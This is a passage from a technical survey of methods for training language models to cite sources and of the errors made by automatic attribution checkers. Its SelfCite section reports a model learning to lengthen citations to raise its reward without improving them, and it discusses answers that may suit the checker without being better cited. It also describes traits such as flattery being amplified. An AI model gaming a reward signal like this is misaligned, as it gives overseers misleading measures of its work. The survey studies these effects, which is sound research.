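| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 42.5% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| Without warm-up | 3.24% | 41.2% | 83.8% |

After the warm-up, the model's citation F1 on ASQA was 23.5, yet 42.5% of its answers passed a strict filter. The filter tests answers based on synthetic documents, while the benchmark uses real passages. The warm-up seems to have taught the model to cite synthetic documents, a skill that didn't carry over to real passages until the model had trained on its own answers. By the third round, the filter rejected only about 4% of the answers, leaving little to correct, which may be why the scores leveled off.

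Huang and colleagues also ran all three rounds without the warm-up, and again without the preference pairs. The table gives citation F1.

| Version | ASQA, round 1 | ASQA, round 3 | ELI5, round 3 | StrategyQA, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 72.0 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 |
| Without warm-up | 34.4 | 62.4 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| Without preference pairs | 44.6 | 57.0 | 25.7 | 32.4 |

By the third round, leaving out the preference pairs hurt performance more than leaving out the warm-up. Huang and colleagues argue that a model can learn what citations look like, such as where to put the markers, from good examples alone, but needs comparisons with its own failures to learn what makes a citation good. Similarly, preference optimization helped more than quotations did in FRONT.

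The pairs also seem to cause most of the decline on ELI5. Without them, the model still included 11.9% of the expected claims after three rounds, the same as after the warm-up. Correctness fell more when the warm-up was skipped. The share of expected answers on ASQA dropped from 35.7% in the first round to 28.6% in the third, even as citations improved. A model that starts with very few acceptable answers may be learning from the ones that are easiest to support.

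Ten passes over the synthetic answers improved citations slowly, and the result was still worse than two passes followed by one round of START's self-training. Citations improved with more questions, but the final results with 1,000 were comparable to those with 5,000.

### How much of the gain comes from TRUE

As with AGREE, TRUE both selects the training answers and computes the citation scores, so START's gains could be inflated.

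To check, two annotators judged 150 answers, 30 from each of five systems (ten per dataset). They marked every statement as fully, partly or not supported. The last column gives citation recall measured with TRUE, averaged over the three full test sets.

| System | Fully supported | Partly supported | Not supported | Recall according to TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 76.2% | 18.3% | 5.5% | 66.2% |
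| ChatGPT, few-shot prompting | 68.5% | 22.1% | 9.4% | not reported |
| Llama-2-13B trained with fine-grained rewards | 58.4% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 52.0% |
| Llama-2-13B trained on Llama-3-70B's answers | 54.6% | 32.4% | 13.0% | 39.2% |
| Self-RAG | 45.7% | 27.5% | 26.8% | 40.8% |

Human evaluation confirmed most of START's advantage over Self-RAG and the model trained on Llama-3-70B's answers. The annotators accepted more of START's statements than TRUE did, as they did for the other systems, whereas they should have accepted fewer if START's answers exploited TRUE's mistakes. START's lead over Self-RAG was 30.5 points according to the annotators and 25.4 according to TRUE. Its lead over the model trained on Llama-3-70B's answers was smaller according to the annotators than according to TRUE, but still 21.6 points.

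The lead over ChatGPT is less certain. If the answers averaged five statements, each percentage is based on about 150 statements, and a 7.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. The annotators also rated START slightly higher than ChatGPT for comprehensiveness (4.6 against 4.4 out of 5) and slightly lower for correctness (3.5 against 3.6).

The annotators rated only the final model, so their ratings don't show whether each round improved the citations. Part of the rise from 72.0 to 80.0 on ASQA after the first round could come from answers that suit TRUE better without being better cited. This risk grows if errors build up when the same checker filters every round.

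### Filtering with a different checker

Using one checker to filter and another to score limits this problem more directly. Aly, Tang and colleagues did this in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024). Their method, CaLF, filters with AlignScore, and TRUE computes the final scores. The two attribution checkers differ in design and training data.

CaLF starts from four human-written answers with citations. The model writes varied answers to further questions, and a program creates extra candidates by swapping their citations. CaLF uses AlignScore to select the candidates that do well on citation recall, citation precision and coverage of the expected facts. The model trains on these and then writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the pass rate stops improving. CaLF needs to be given a list of expected facts for each question, whereas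 START generates its own.

CaLF also changes the training objective, which in ordinary fine-tuning weights every word equally. It estimates how much each word affects AlignScore's judgment and gives more weight to influential words, such as names. Citation markers get the full weight of 1. On ASQA, one model's citation recall rose from 57.5% to 75.8% after training on the filtered answers, and to 84.1% with the weights as well.

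*FineRef* builds on CaLF by training the model to correct itself. The model writes an answer, labels each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant, and writes a better version. GPT-4o supplies the first corrections. For the next three passes, the model produces its own, and the program keeps a correction only if it improves both the citations and the correctness of the answer. AlignScore and a second classifier replace the model's labels with their own, so that the model doesn't learn from its mistaken judgments. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning.

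The table compares the two methods on Mistral-Orca-7B, an open model trained to follow instructions:

| Training | ASQA citation F1 | ASQA correctness | ELI5 citation F1 | ELI5 correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, few-shot prompting | 55.6 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the four human examples | 62.6 | 38.4 | 57.7 | 17.3 |
| CaLF | 81.5 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 18.4 |
| FineRef | 84.9 | 43.1 | 76.3 | 21.4 |

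CaLF's large gains show that self-training can work when different models filter the training data and score the results. On ELI5, CaLF, like START, improves citations but includes fewer of the expected claims in its answers. FineRef avoids this loss of claims, possibly because its filter compares answers with real reference answers and rejects corrections that don't make them more correct. Removing the passes on self-generated corrections lowered FineRef's citation F1 on ASQA by 3.7 points and its correctness by 2.3.

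### A3: real documents and deliberately bad citations

*A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also generates data for both fine-tuning and preference optimization, but from real documents and in a single round. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied citation length.) A3 stands for "Automatic Alignment Framework for Attributed Text Generation". It uses no human annotation, but GPT-4 writes most of its questions and answers, so unlike START it depends on a stronger model.

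For half of the examples, GPT-4 summarizes one Wikipedia passage and then writes a question that the summary answers. The other half use several passages about linked subjects. When the team combined random passages, the answers usually cited only one of them. TRUE then removes every example with a citation F1 below 0.9, leaving 13,225 of 31,823. Finally, a program adds random passages as distractors and shuffles the order.

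For preference optimization, A3 spoils good answers on purpose. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how old Somerset Maugham was when he published *The Moon and Sixpence*. Passage 1 gives his date of birth, passage 2 gives the date of publication, and passage 3 is about the decorator Syrie Maugham. The preferred answer is "about 45", citing passages 1 and 2. A3 has four ways to make a worse one:

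| Change | Possible rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Add a random citation | "About 45", citing passages 1, 2 and 3 |
| Remove a citation | "About 45", citing only passage 1 |
| Replace a citation | "About 45", citing passages 1 and 3 |
| Answer from irrelevant passages only | Syrie Maugham's age |

A3 and START both trained Llama-2-13B, and TRUE scored both:

| Training | ASQA citation F1 | ASQA correctness | ELI5 citation F1 | ELI5 correctness |
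|---|---|---|---|---|
| START, warm-up only | 23.5 | 39.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| START, three rounds | 80.0 | 44.2 | 65.6 | 9.6 |
| A3, fine-tuning only | 79.7 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 9.1 |
| A3, with preference optimization | 82.4 | 31.7 | 42.1 | 8.9 |

A3's fine-tuning alone nearly matched START's final citation score on ASQA. This casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' explanation that their warm-up was weak because direct fine-tuning can't easily teach a model to combine sources. A3 used about 13 times as many examples, which contained real passages, were written by a stronger model and passed a strict filter. One or more of these differences probably matters more than the training method. However, START's answers were much more correct on ASQA, and its citations were much better on ELI5.

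Preference optimization helped A3's Mistral-7B model more. Its citation recall on ELI5 rose from 37.6% to 60.7%, but the share of expected claims its answers covered fell from 8.6% to 6.0%, a pattern also seen in START.

Wang and colleagues also filtered with a different entailment model but still used TRUE to compute the scores. For a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on Wikipedia and scientific papers, this change lowered citation recall on ASQA from 81.5% to 81.0% and raised precision from 80.6% to 80.9%. Using TRUE for both filtering and scoring therefore gave almost no advantage in this test, though A3 filters only once and the scores come from single runs.

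The filter still lets poor examples through. Three students read 100 examples from the finished dataset and judged that the evidence was sufficient in 78% of them, even though all had passed a threshold of 0.9. A lower threshold would not have been worth using, because in a test with Llama-2-7B, only a high threshold gave better citations than no filter.

### Replacing the checker with the model's own probabilities

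Huang and colleagues name START's reliance on TRUE as a limitation and suggest looking for a signal inside the model itself. Chuang and colleagues developed such a signal for SelfCite, the method that improved LongCite-8B's citations. It rests on the idea that removing good evidence should make a statement harder to produce. For a statement r, a document C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is

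Reward = log P(r | E alone) − log P(r | C without E).

The reward, which doesn't use an entailment model, is high if the model would probably write the statement from the cited sentences alone but not without them. The model proposes ten sets of citations for each statement, though on average fewer than five are distinct, and the program keeps the set with the highest reward. The statement doesn't change, so the model can't earn a higher reward by making claims that are easier to support, as it could in START. The model is then trained to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones.

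The reward also tends to slightly favor longer citations. In an experiment on HotpotQA, the model learned to lengthen its citations instead of improving them, and its citation F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the preferred ones, and F1 rose to 71.5. They also repeated the training for three rounds, with new questions each time. As with START, the first round helped most, but here GPT-4o scored the citations and had no part in choosing them.

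LongCite-8B had already learned to cite from GLM-4's examples. To avoid relying on those examples too, Chuang and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B chat model on 11,000 examples whose citations came from another method that removes parts of the text. The trained model's citation F1 on LongBench-Cite was 65.7, and preference training raised it to 69.9. Choosing the best of ten citations when answering then raised it to 71.5, close to LongCite-8B's 73.8. Correctness fell from the original chat model's 71.7 to 64.7, which they attribute to leaving general instructions out of the fine-tuning data.

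SelfCite's reward identifies the text that the model relied on, which may not support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and bases a false claim on it, removing the sentence will make the claim less likely, so the reward will favor citing that sentence.

Chuang and colleagues also tried creating bad citations by randomly shifting the cited spans, much as A3 makes its bad citations at random. This lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 41.6. They suggest that random shifts don't resemble the mistakes a model actually makes. A3 may have avoided this problem because its models choose among a handful of passages, where a random wrong choice is a fairly realistic mistake. In a document of several hundred sentences, a random span is usually easy to reject, so learning to reject it does little to teach a model which of two neighboring sentences to cite.

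## What attribution checkers get wrong

SelfCite tried to compute its reward without an attribution checker. Most of the other systems train on the examples their checker accepts, so the checker's mistakes end up in the training data.

A checker can accept an unsupported statement (a false acceptance) or reject a supported one (a false rejection). False acceptances add bad citations to the training data for the model to copy. False rejections leave the remaining data accurate but smaller and less varied, because checkers tend to reject the same kinds of good statement. In preference optimization, a false rejection can also make a well-cited answer the rejected half of a pair, which trains the model to avoid it.

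### What a filter lets through

Suppose a model writes 100 statements, 60 of them well supported. The checker accepts 85% of the supported statements and 30% of the others.

| | Written | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Unsupported | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 37 |

Of the 63 statements that pass the filter, 51 (81%) have good support. Filtering raised that share from 60%, but almost one in five training statements still has a bad citation, and about a quarter of the discarded statements also had good support.

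In general, if p is the share of supported statements before filtering, a the share of these that the checker accepts, and b the share of unsupported statements that it accepts, then

share supported after filtering = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

The result depends heavily on p. With the same checker, a model that supports 90% of its statements ends up with data in which 96% of statements are supported, while one that supports 25% ends up with 49%. The weakest models, which have the most to learn, therefore get the worst data. False rejections also affect the quality of the data less than false acceptances. Halving false acceptances to 15% would raise the supported share in the example from 81% to 89%, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 83%.

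SynSciQA's second filter and START accept an answer only if every statement passes the checker. If the checker's errors are independent, a fully supported answer of five statements passes 44% of the time, and one with a single unsupported statement passes 16% of the time. The rule therefore removes most bad answers, but also more than half of the fully supported ones.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

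Researchers usually rank checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements a checker accepts and the share of unsupported statements it rejects. The hypothetical checker above scores 77.5%, about the same as the best real checkers at the start of 2025.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. The two most accurate were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for this task, with a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4-turbo, with 76.2%. The paper split one dataset into its four parts, giving 14 sets. On 5 of these sets, fewer than half of the claims that either of the two checkers flagged as unsupported were flagged by both. On 9 sets, fewer than 65% were.

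The two leading checkers, MiniCheck and GPT-4-turbo, were worse at rejecting unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones. On average, MiniCheck accepted 31% of the unsupported claims and rejected 16% of the supported ones, while GPT-4-turbo accepted 34% and rejected 12%. The balance between these errors also varied by dataset. On ExpertQA, both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and MiniCheck only 53%.

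Such differences can distort the measured quality of a system. People found an unsupported sentence in 49% of one model's interview summaries. The rate was 19% when GPT-4-turbo did the checking and 79% with a smaller MiniCheck model, although the two checkers had almost identical balanced accuracy on that dataset. Comparisons between systems were more reliable. In 20% to 26% of cases, the two leading checkers misjudged whether two systems differed significantly, but no checker reversed the order of a pair that did.

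*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested TRUE and GPT-4 on seven datasets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Their overall scores were similar, but averaging the published errors over the seven datasets shows that each made a different mix of errors. The last two columns show the results of the filtering formula when 60% of statements are supported.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Share of statements that pass | Share supported after filtering |
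|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 18% | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 33% | 15% | 64% | 79% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 46% | 7% | 74% | 75% |

TRUE would therefore give cleaner training data than GPT-4, but less of it. These are averages, though, and TRUE's error rates vary widely between datasets. On a set of long answers to ELI5 questions, it accepted 2% of the unsupported claims and rejected 36% of the supported ones. On ExpertQA, it accepted 36% and rejected 55%, so it did little better than guessing.

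### Small details, copied wording and paraphrase

Li and colleagues also read 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66%, the model had mishandled a detail in the claim or the evidence. For example, it accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor to his party, based on a source in which he "fell out of favor with the regime". Stricter prompts mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Giving the model the question didn't help either, because it sometimes rejected a supported claim for not answering it.

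Another 27% of the mistakes arose because the annotators had read whole web pages, while GPT-3.5 received only extracts. In one case, the claim was that Kellie Pickler had won a season of a dancing competition, and the extract named the winner only as "Pickler". The annotators marked the claim as unsupported, but GPT-3.5 accepted it, as many readers would.

Details are especially easy to miss in copied text. Suppose a passage reads: "The Øresund Bridge, which links Copenhagen in Denmark with Malmö in Sweden, opened to traffic in July 2000." Here are two statements that cite it:

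- "The Øresund Bridge, which links Copenhagen in Denmark with Malmö in Sweden, opened to traffic in July 2005."
- "Drivers could cross from Denmark to Sweden by bridge from the summer of 2000."

The first statement is wrong, but 16 of its 17 pairs of neighboring words also occur in the passage, while the second is right and shares no pair with it. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by this overlap. Among the claims in summaries and long answers that copied the most, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported ones. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed a lot from the source.

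A filter with this flaw favors answers that stay close to the wording of their sources, even those that copy a sentence but get one detail wrong. It also removes good paraphrases, which are often easier to read and show more understanding of the source.

### Evidence in two parts of a document

Some checkers, including TRUE, can read only a limited amount of text at once. For a longer document, a program cuts the text into pieces, checks the claim against each piece and keeps the best result:

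A(d, c) = the highest of A(d₁, c), A(d₂, c), …, A(d_K, c),

where A is the checker's judgment of claim c and d₁ to d_K are the pieces of document d. Suppose page 2 of a company report gives the number of employees at its Oslo office as 400, and page 30 mentions that this office closed in 2019. The claim "The company closed an office of 400 people in 2019" fails against both pages, although the report supports it.

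Godbole and Jia tested the effect of splitting documents by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and again on pieces of about 500 tokens. On WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia statements with the web pages they cite, splitting raised false rejections from 16% to 36% and lowered false acceptances from 14% to 10%. Splitting did the most harm when it separated words that the claim used together.

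The 100-word passages in ALCE are short enough to avoid this problem. But AGREE compares each sentence with one passage at a time, so it similarly loses statements that need two sources.

### How closely checkers agree with people

Raw agreement between a checker and a person can be misleading. If each accepts 90 of 100 statements at random, they will agree on about 82 of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

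κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If a checker and a person agree on 90 of 100 statements, and chance alone would produce agreement on 82, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance can make a checker look much less reliable. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which evaluated disaster reports, four language-model judges all agreed with people at least 70% of the time, but only one had a κ of 0.7. Another judge's κ was 0.76 on reports by professionals and 0.47 on machine-written reports, which are closer to synthetic training data.

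Zhang and colleagues labelled statements and citations from LongCite's tests by hand and used κ to measure how closely TRUE and GPT-4o agreed with those labels. In the table, partial support counts as no support for citation recall.

| Checker | Recall: agreement | Recall: κ | Precision: agreement | Precision: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, with ALCE's rules | 64.7% | 0.247 | 47.4% | 0.146 |
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 0.593 | 88.8% | 0.655 |

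TRUE agreed with people on fewer than half of the citations when judging precision. Its κ is still slightly above 0 because people accepted most citations and TRUE rejected most, so chance alone would produce agreement on only about 38%.

The comparison favors GPT-4o over TRUE because the annotators followed LongBench-Cite's rules. Unlike ALCE's rules, these give credit to any citation that supports part of a statement, and to introductory sentences without citations. Some of the test texts are also in Chinese, and TRUE was trained on English examples.

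Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing unclear pronouns in the cited extracts with names before GPT-4o checks them, which would make each evaluation more expensive. The statements being checked can also contain unclear pronouns. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They first removed about 42% of the examples because nobody could check their statements out of context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

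Entailment models have done much better on short English passages. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's scoring identified 82% of the sentences whose citations people judged insufficient, and that 84% of the sentences it flagged were insufficient. It was less reliable for irrelevant citations, because about a third of those it flagged were useful, often as partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024), which extends this scoring to citations in the middle of sentences, reports an average κ of 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision against annotators on ASQA. These results are close to GPT-4o's on LongCite's tests. So TRUE's poor results on LongCite's tests don't imply that it filtered badly for AGREE or START, which used it on short English texts.

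### Mistakes in the human labels

Some apparent errors by checkers are due to annotators' mistakes or ambiguous examples. Seo and colleagues manually examined 344 examples where language models disagreed with the human label and gave plausible reasons. They found that 117 of the 1,749 examples in their collection had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, about 16% in total. One ambiguous example required knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

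Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the rankings. Among nine checkers, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Every checker's score also rose, with o1's going from 72.7 to 85.4. Part of this rise comes from the search method, which could find only labels that differed from models' answers. It therefore removed many disagreements with models but no mistakes that people and models had both made.

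The labels on AggreFact-CNN's news summaries changed most. Of the 47 summaries originally labeled unsupported, Seo and colleagues kept that label on only 21. This dataset also has some of the highest false acceptance rates, with GPT-4-turbo accepting 71% of the unsupported summaries, so checkers may miss fewer errors in copied news text than the published scores suggest.

### Checkers in 2026

By November 2026, the highest published averages on LLM-AggreFact had reached only about 79.5%, roughly two points above the leaders of early 2025. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) measured both kinds of error for several current checkers. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells the system the paper describes. The first two rows cover all 29,320 test claims, and the third covers a sample of 2,992.

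| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial checking model | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| GauntletScore, which combines three models | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% |

The commercial model makes much the same errors as the leading checkers of early 2025. On AggreFact-CNN, it caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore caught 33. Only GauntletScore got 15 of the summaries right, about half of them because it checks a summary one sentence at a time.

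Small checkers have improved too, but can fail on unfamiliar subjects. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. The model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark its training data came from, against 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck-7B scored 50%, no better than guessing.

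Language models can check attribution very well when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged whether quotations supported clinical claims fully, partly or not at all. On 70 examples, its agreement with two annotators (κ) was 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with annotators 80% to 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

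### One set of reports, five error rates

The share of citations judged unsupported depends heavily on the checker's standard. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026), Goo, Kim and colleagues had four open models answer scientific questions, both with the prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2 and without either system. Five checkers then judged the same citations, and the share they reported as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. For any one set of answers, the strictest checker's figure was three to six times the most lenient checker's.

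Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on 208 human-labeled examples from SciFact. The last two columns again show the results of the filtering formula when 60% of the statements are supported.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Share of statements that pass | Share supported after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 72% | 74% |
| OpenScholar's citation check | 50% | 92% | 33% | 90% |
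| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 31% | 89% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 20% | 91% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% | 16% | 93% |

AttrScore comes from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), which trained small checkers on data from related tasks. RAGAS is a widely used set of automatic measures for systems that search before answering. The strict checkers' high error rates on the scientific answers come largely from false rejections. GPT-4o rejected more than half of the supported claims here, although it had agreed well with people in LongCite's tests, so its reliability in one setting is weak evidence of its reliability in another.

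Three of the checkers produce a score as well as a verdict, and their scores separated good claims from bad ones about equally well. Much of the difference between their verdicts therefore comes from their cutoff scores, which a researcher can adjust.

On 300 citations from the scientific answers, AttrScore and GPT-4o agreed 92% of the time. But the published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only 5 in common (κ = 0.26). Researchers who studied only the flagged citations would get quite different impressions of the errors depending on which checker they used.

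### Would a jury of checkers help?

One remedy is to have several checkers vote. Suppose three checkers each accepted 30% of unsupported statements and rejected 15% of supported ones. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would lower these rates to 22% and 6%. In the first example, this would raise the share of accepted statements that are supported from 81% to 87%.

Goo and colleagues argue that a jury of checkers doesn't solve the problem, because if the checkers' standards are arbitrary, their vote still has no connection to the truth. They didn't test this, and their newest checker was GPT-4o. But their SciFact results illustrate the point. Four of the five checkers rejected at least half of the supported claims, so a majority vote would probably be too strict as well.

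The assumption that different checkers make independent errors is also doubtful. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built only to make decisions, on grading tasks other than citation. The language models repeated almost all of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Using Jev first, then a language model when Jev's confidence was low, gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible thresholds.

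GauntletScore directly tests whether a jury of three models checks claims better than each model alone. The jury scored 1.7 and 2.2 points higher than two of the models. It scored only 0.4 points higher than the third, the frontier model, and on this sample that difference is well within the margin of error. A jury can improve on cheap checkers, but there is little evidence that it beats the best one available.

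Goo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with human labels instead. People mark a sample of n unsupported citations, the checker scores them, and a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share t of such citations in future, the threshold is the score at position

k = (n + 1) × t, rounded up.

With 199 marked citations and a target of 90%, k is 180, so the system flags every citation that scores no higher than the 180th-lowest score among them. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations even with a poor checker, but the system will then also flag many supported ones.

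The guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the marked ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold to catch 90% of errors, using irrelevant passages from the same scientific paper, which are easy to reject. That threshold caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, whose evidence is on the right subject but contradicts the claim or doesn't establish it. Catching 90% of those would have required flagging about 46% of all citations in the scientific answers. A researcher who tested a filter only on random distractors, like those in START's and A3's data, could overestimate it in the same way.

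## Whether repeated filtering magnifies a checker's errors

Human labels can help researchers choose a checker's threshold for one batch of answers. But START and CaLF filter several batches, and each later batch comes from a model trained on the answers that passed the previous round. Mistakes that the checker tends to accept could therefore become more common with each round.

### How the mix of statements changes

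Suppose a model writes several types of statement and, after training, reproduces the mix in its training data exactly. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of what the model writes, and the checker accepts a fraction aᵢ of that type, its share after one round is

new xᵢ = xᵢ × aᵢ ÷ (average pass rate),

where the average pass rate is the sum of x × a over all types. Types that pass more often than average grow, and the others shrink. After n rounds, the shares are proportional to xᵢ × aᵢⁿ.

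Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a model's statements are well supported, 30% contain obvious errors, and 10% are blind-spot errors, meaning unsupported statements of a kind that the checker accepts unusually often. The checker accepts 85% of the supported statements and 10% of the obvious errors. The table shows what happens if it accepts 50% or 95% of the blind-spot errors.

| | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
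|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind-spot errors pass at 50%** | | | | |
| All errors | 40% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Blind-spot errors | 10% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Average pass rate | 59.0% | 78.2% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| **Blind-spot errors pass at 95%** | | | | |
| All errors | 40% | 19.7% | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| Blind-spot errors | 10% | 15.0% | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Average pass rate | 63.5% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 86.8% |

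At 50%, repeated filtering works well, although nearly all the errors left after three rounds are blind-spot errors. At 95%, the total falls at first because the obvious errors disappear, then rises as the ratio of blind-spot errors to supported statements grows by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, each round. By round 13, the model would make more errors than it did at the start.

The average pass rate must rise in both cases, because each round increases it by the variance of the pass rates divided by their average. START's filter accepted more answers in every round, as expected whether or not blind-spot errors were spreading.

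Blind-spot errors spread only if they pass the checker more often than well-supported statements do. Godbole and Jia's checkers missed about half of the unsupported claims in heavily copied text, which is closer to the 50% case. But a strict checker isn't necessarily safer. In Goo and colleagues' SciFact test, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims, so an error that passed a filter like that half the time would still spread.

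False rejections compound in the same way. Suppose a fifth of the supported statements need two sources, and the checker accepts 50% of these and 95% of the rest. After three rounds, the two-source statements would fall from 20% to 3.5% of the supported statements. The model would have almost stopped combining sources, and its citation scores wouldn't show the change.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar equation for reinforcement learning, with only two types of answer, good and bad. The share of bad answers, p, changes at the rate

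dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the pass rate of good answers minus that of bad ones. If J is positive, bad answers die out, however noisy the checker is. If it is negative, they take over. Experiments on Python programs with artificial noise changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

The equation treats all bad answers to a question as equally likely to pass. In the 95% case above, J starts at 0.54, which looks safe, but drops to 0.10 after the first round and −0.07 after the second, because the errors that survive are the ones the checker accepts. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that pass rates can drift during training, so measuring the checker beforehand may not predict the outcome.

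The illustration also assumes that the pass rate of each type stays constant, that training introduces no new kinds of error, and that every round uses only new synthetic data. Its filter judges statements one at a time, whereas START rejects a whole answer for one bad statement.

### Does a model reproduce its training mix?

The assumption that a model reproduces its training mix is roughly right for supervised fine-tuning, judging by an experiment without a filter. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and then trained each successor on the previous model's answers. A language model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted it as amplified if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

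Traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per round, one trait stayed about constant, and in longer runs it lasted for at least 20 rounds. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of conversations, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. With very few examples, adding two more to the starting set could make a trait fade instead of grow.

Preference optimization gave different results. In each round, Roe and colleagues trained the latest model to prefer its own answers to the original model's. Traits then grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting from the original model in every round mostly prevented this. These traits are matters of style and belief, so citation errors may not grow in the same way. But START and SelfCite also use preference optimization, and an error that often appears in the preferred answers could spread faster than the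 formula predicts.

### A proof that retraining converges to the checker's view

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved where repeated filtering leads in a much simpler setting, linear regression. The model estimates a list of coefficients, θ*, from noisy data:

y = xᵀθ* + noise.

It first fits some real data. In each round it then generates new values of y, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model fits the accepted values. The verifier has its own version of the coefficients, θ_c, called its "knowledge center". It accepts a value if

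|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

or in words, if y is close enough to what the verifier's own coefficients predict. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true θ*.

The theorem covers synthetic data with a particular, evenly balanced design. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and θ_c is at most

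ρ²ᵏ × (the expected squared distance at the start) + a noise term,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes as the number of accepted examples per round grows. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's coefficients, whether or not they are right. Strictness affects how fast it gets there but not where it ends up.

Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases, which a single coefficient can illustrate. Ignoring noise, suppose its true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 8, and each round halves the estimate's distance to the knowledge center.

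| Verifier's bias | Knowledge center | Estimates, from the start to round 3 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8, 9, 9.5, 9.75 | reaches the true value |
| Mild | 11 | 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 | improves, then moves past the true value to 11 |
| Strong | 4 | 8, 6, 5, 4.5 | gets steadily worse |

Yi and colleagues consider mild bias the most realistic case. In their theory, the early improvement comes from removing random variation, and for a while this benefit can outweigh the harm from a small bias.

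Three experiments agreed with the theory, although they tested different parts of it:

- In a 60-round regression simulation with a biased verifier, the estimates converged to the verifier's coefficients instead of the true ones.
- A model that draws handwritten digits started with 500 real images. In each round it trained on the 10% of its own images that a classifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, its best score on FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, was 21.2, against 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker classifiers, quality leveled off early or got worse.
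- A language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries for 15 rounds and trained on the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its scores rose and then leveled off, while training without a filter brought no clear improvement.

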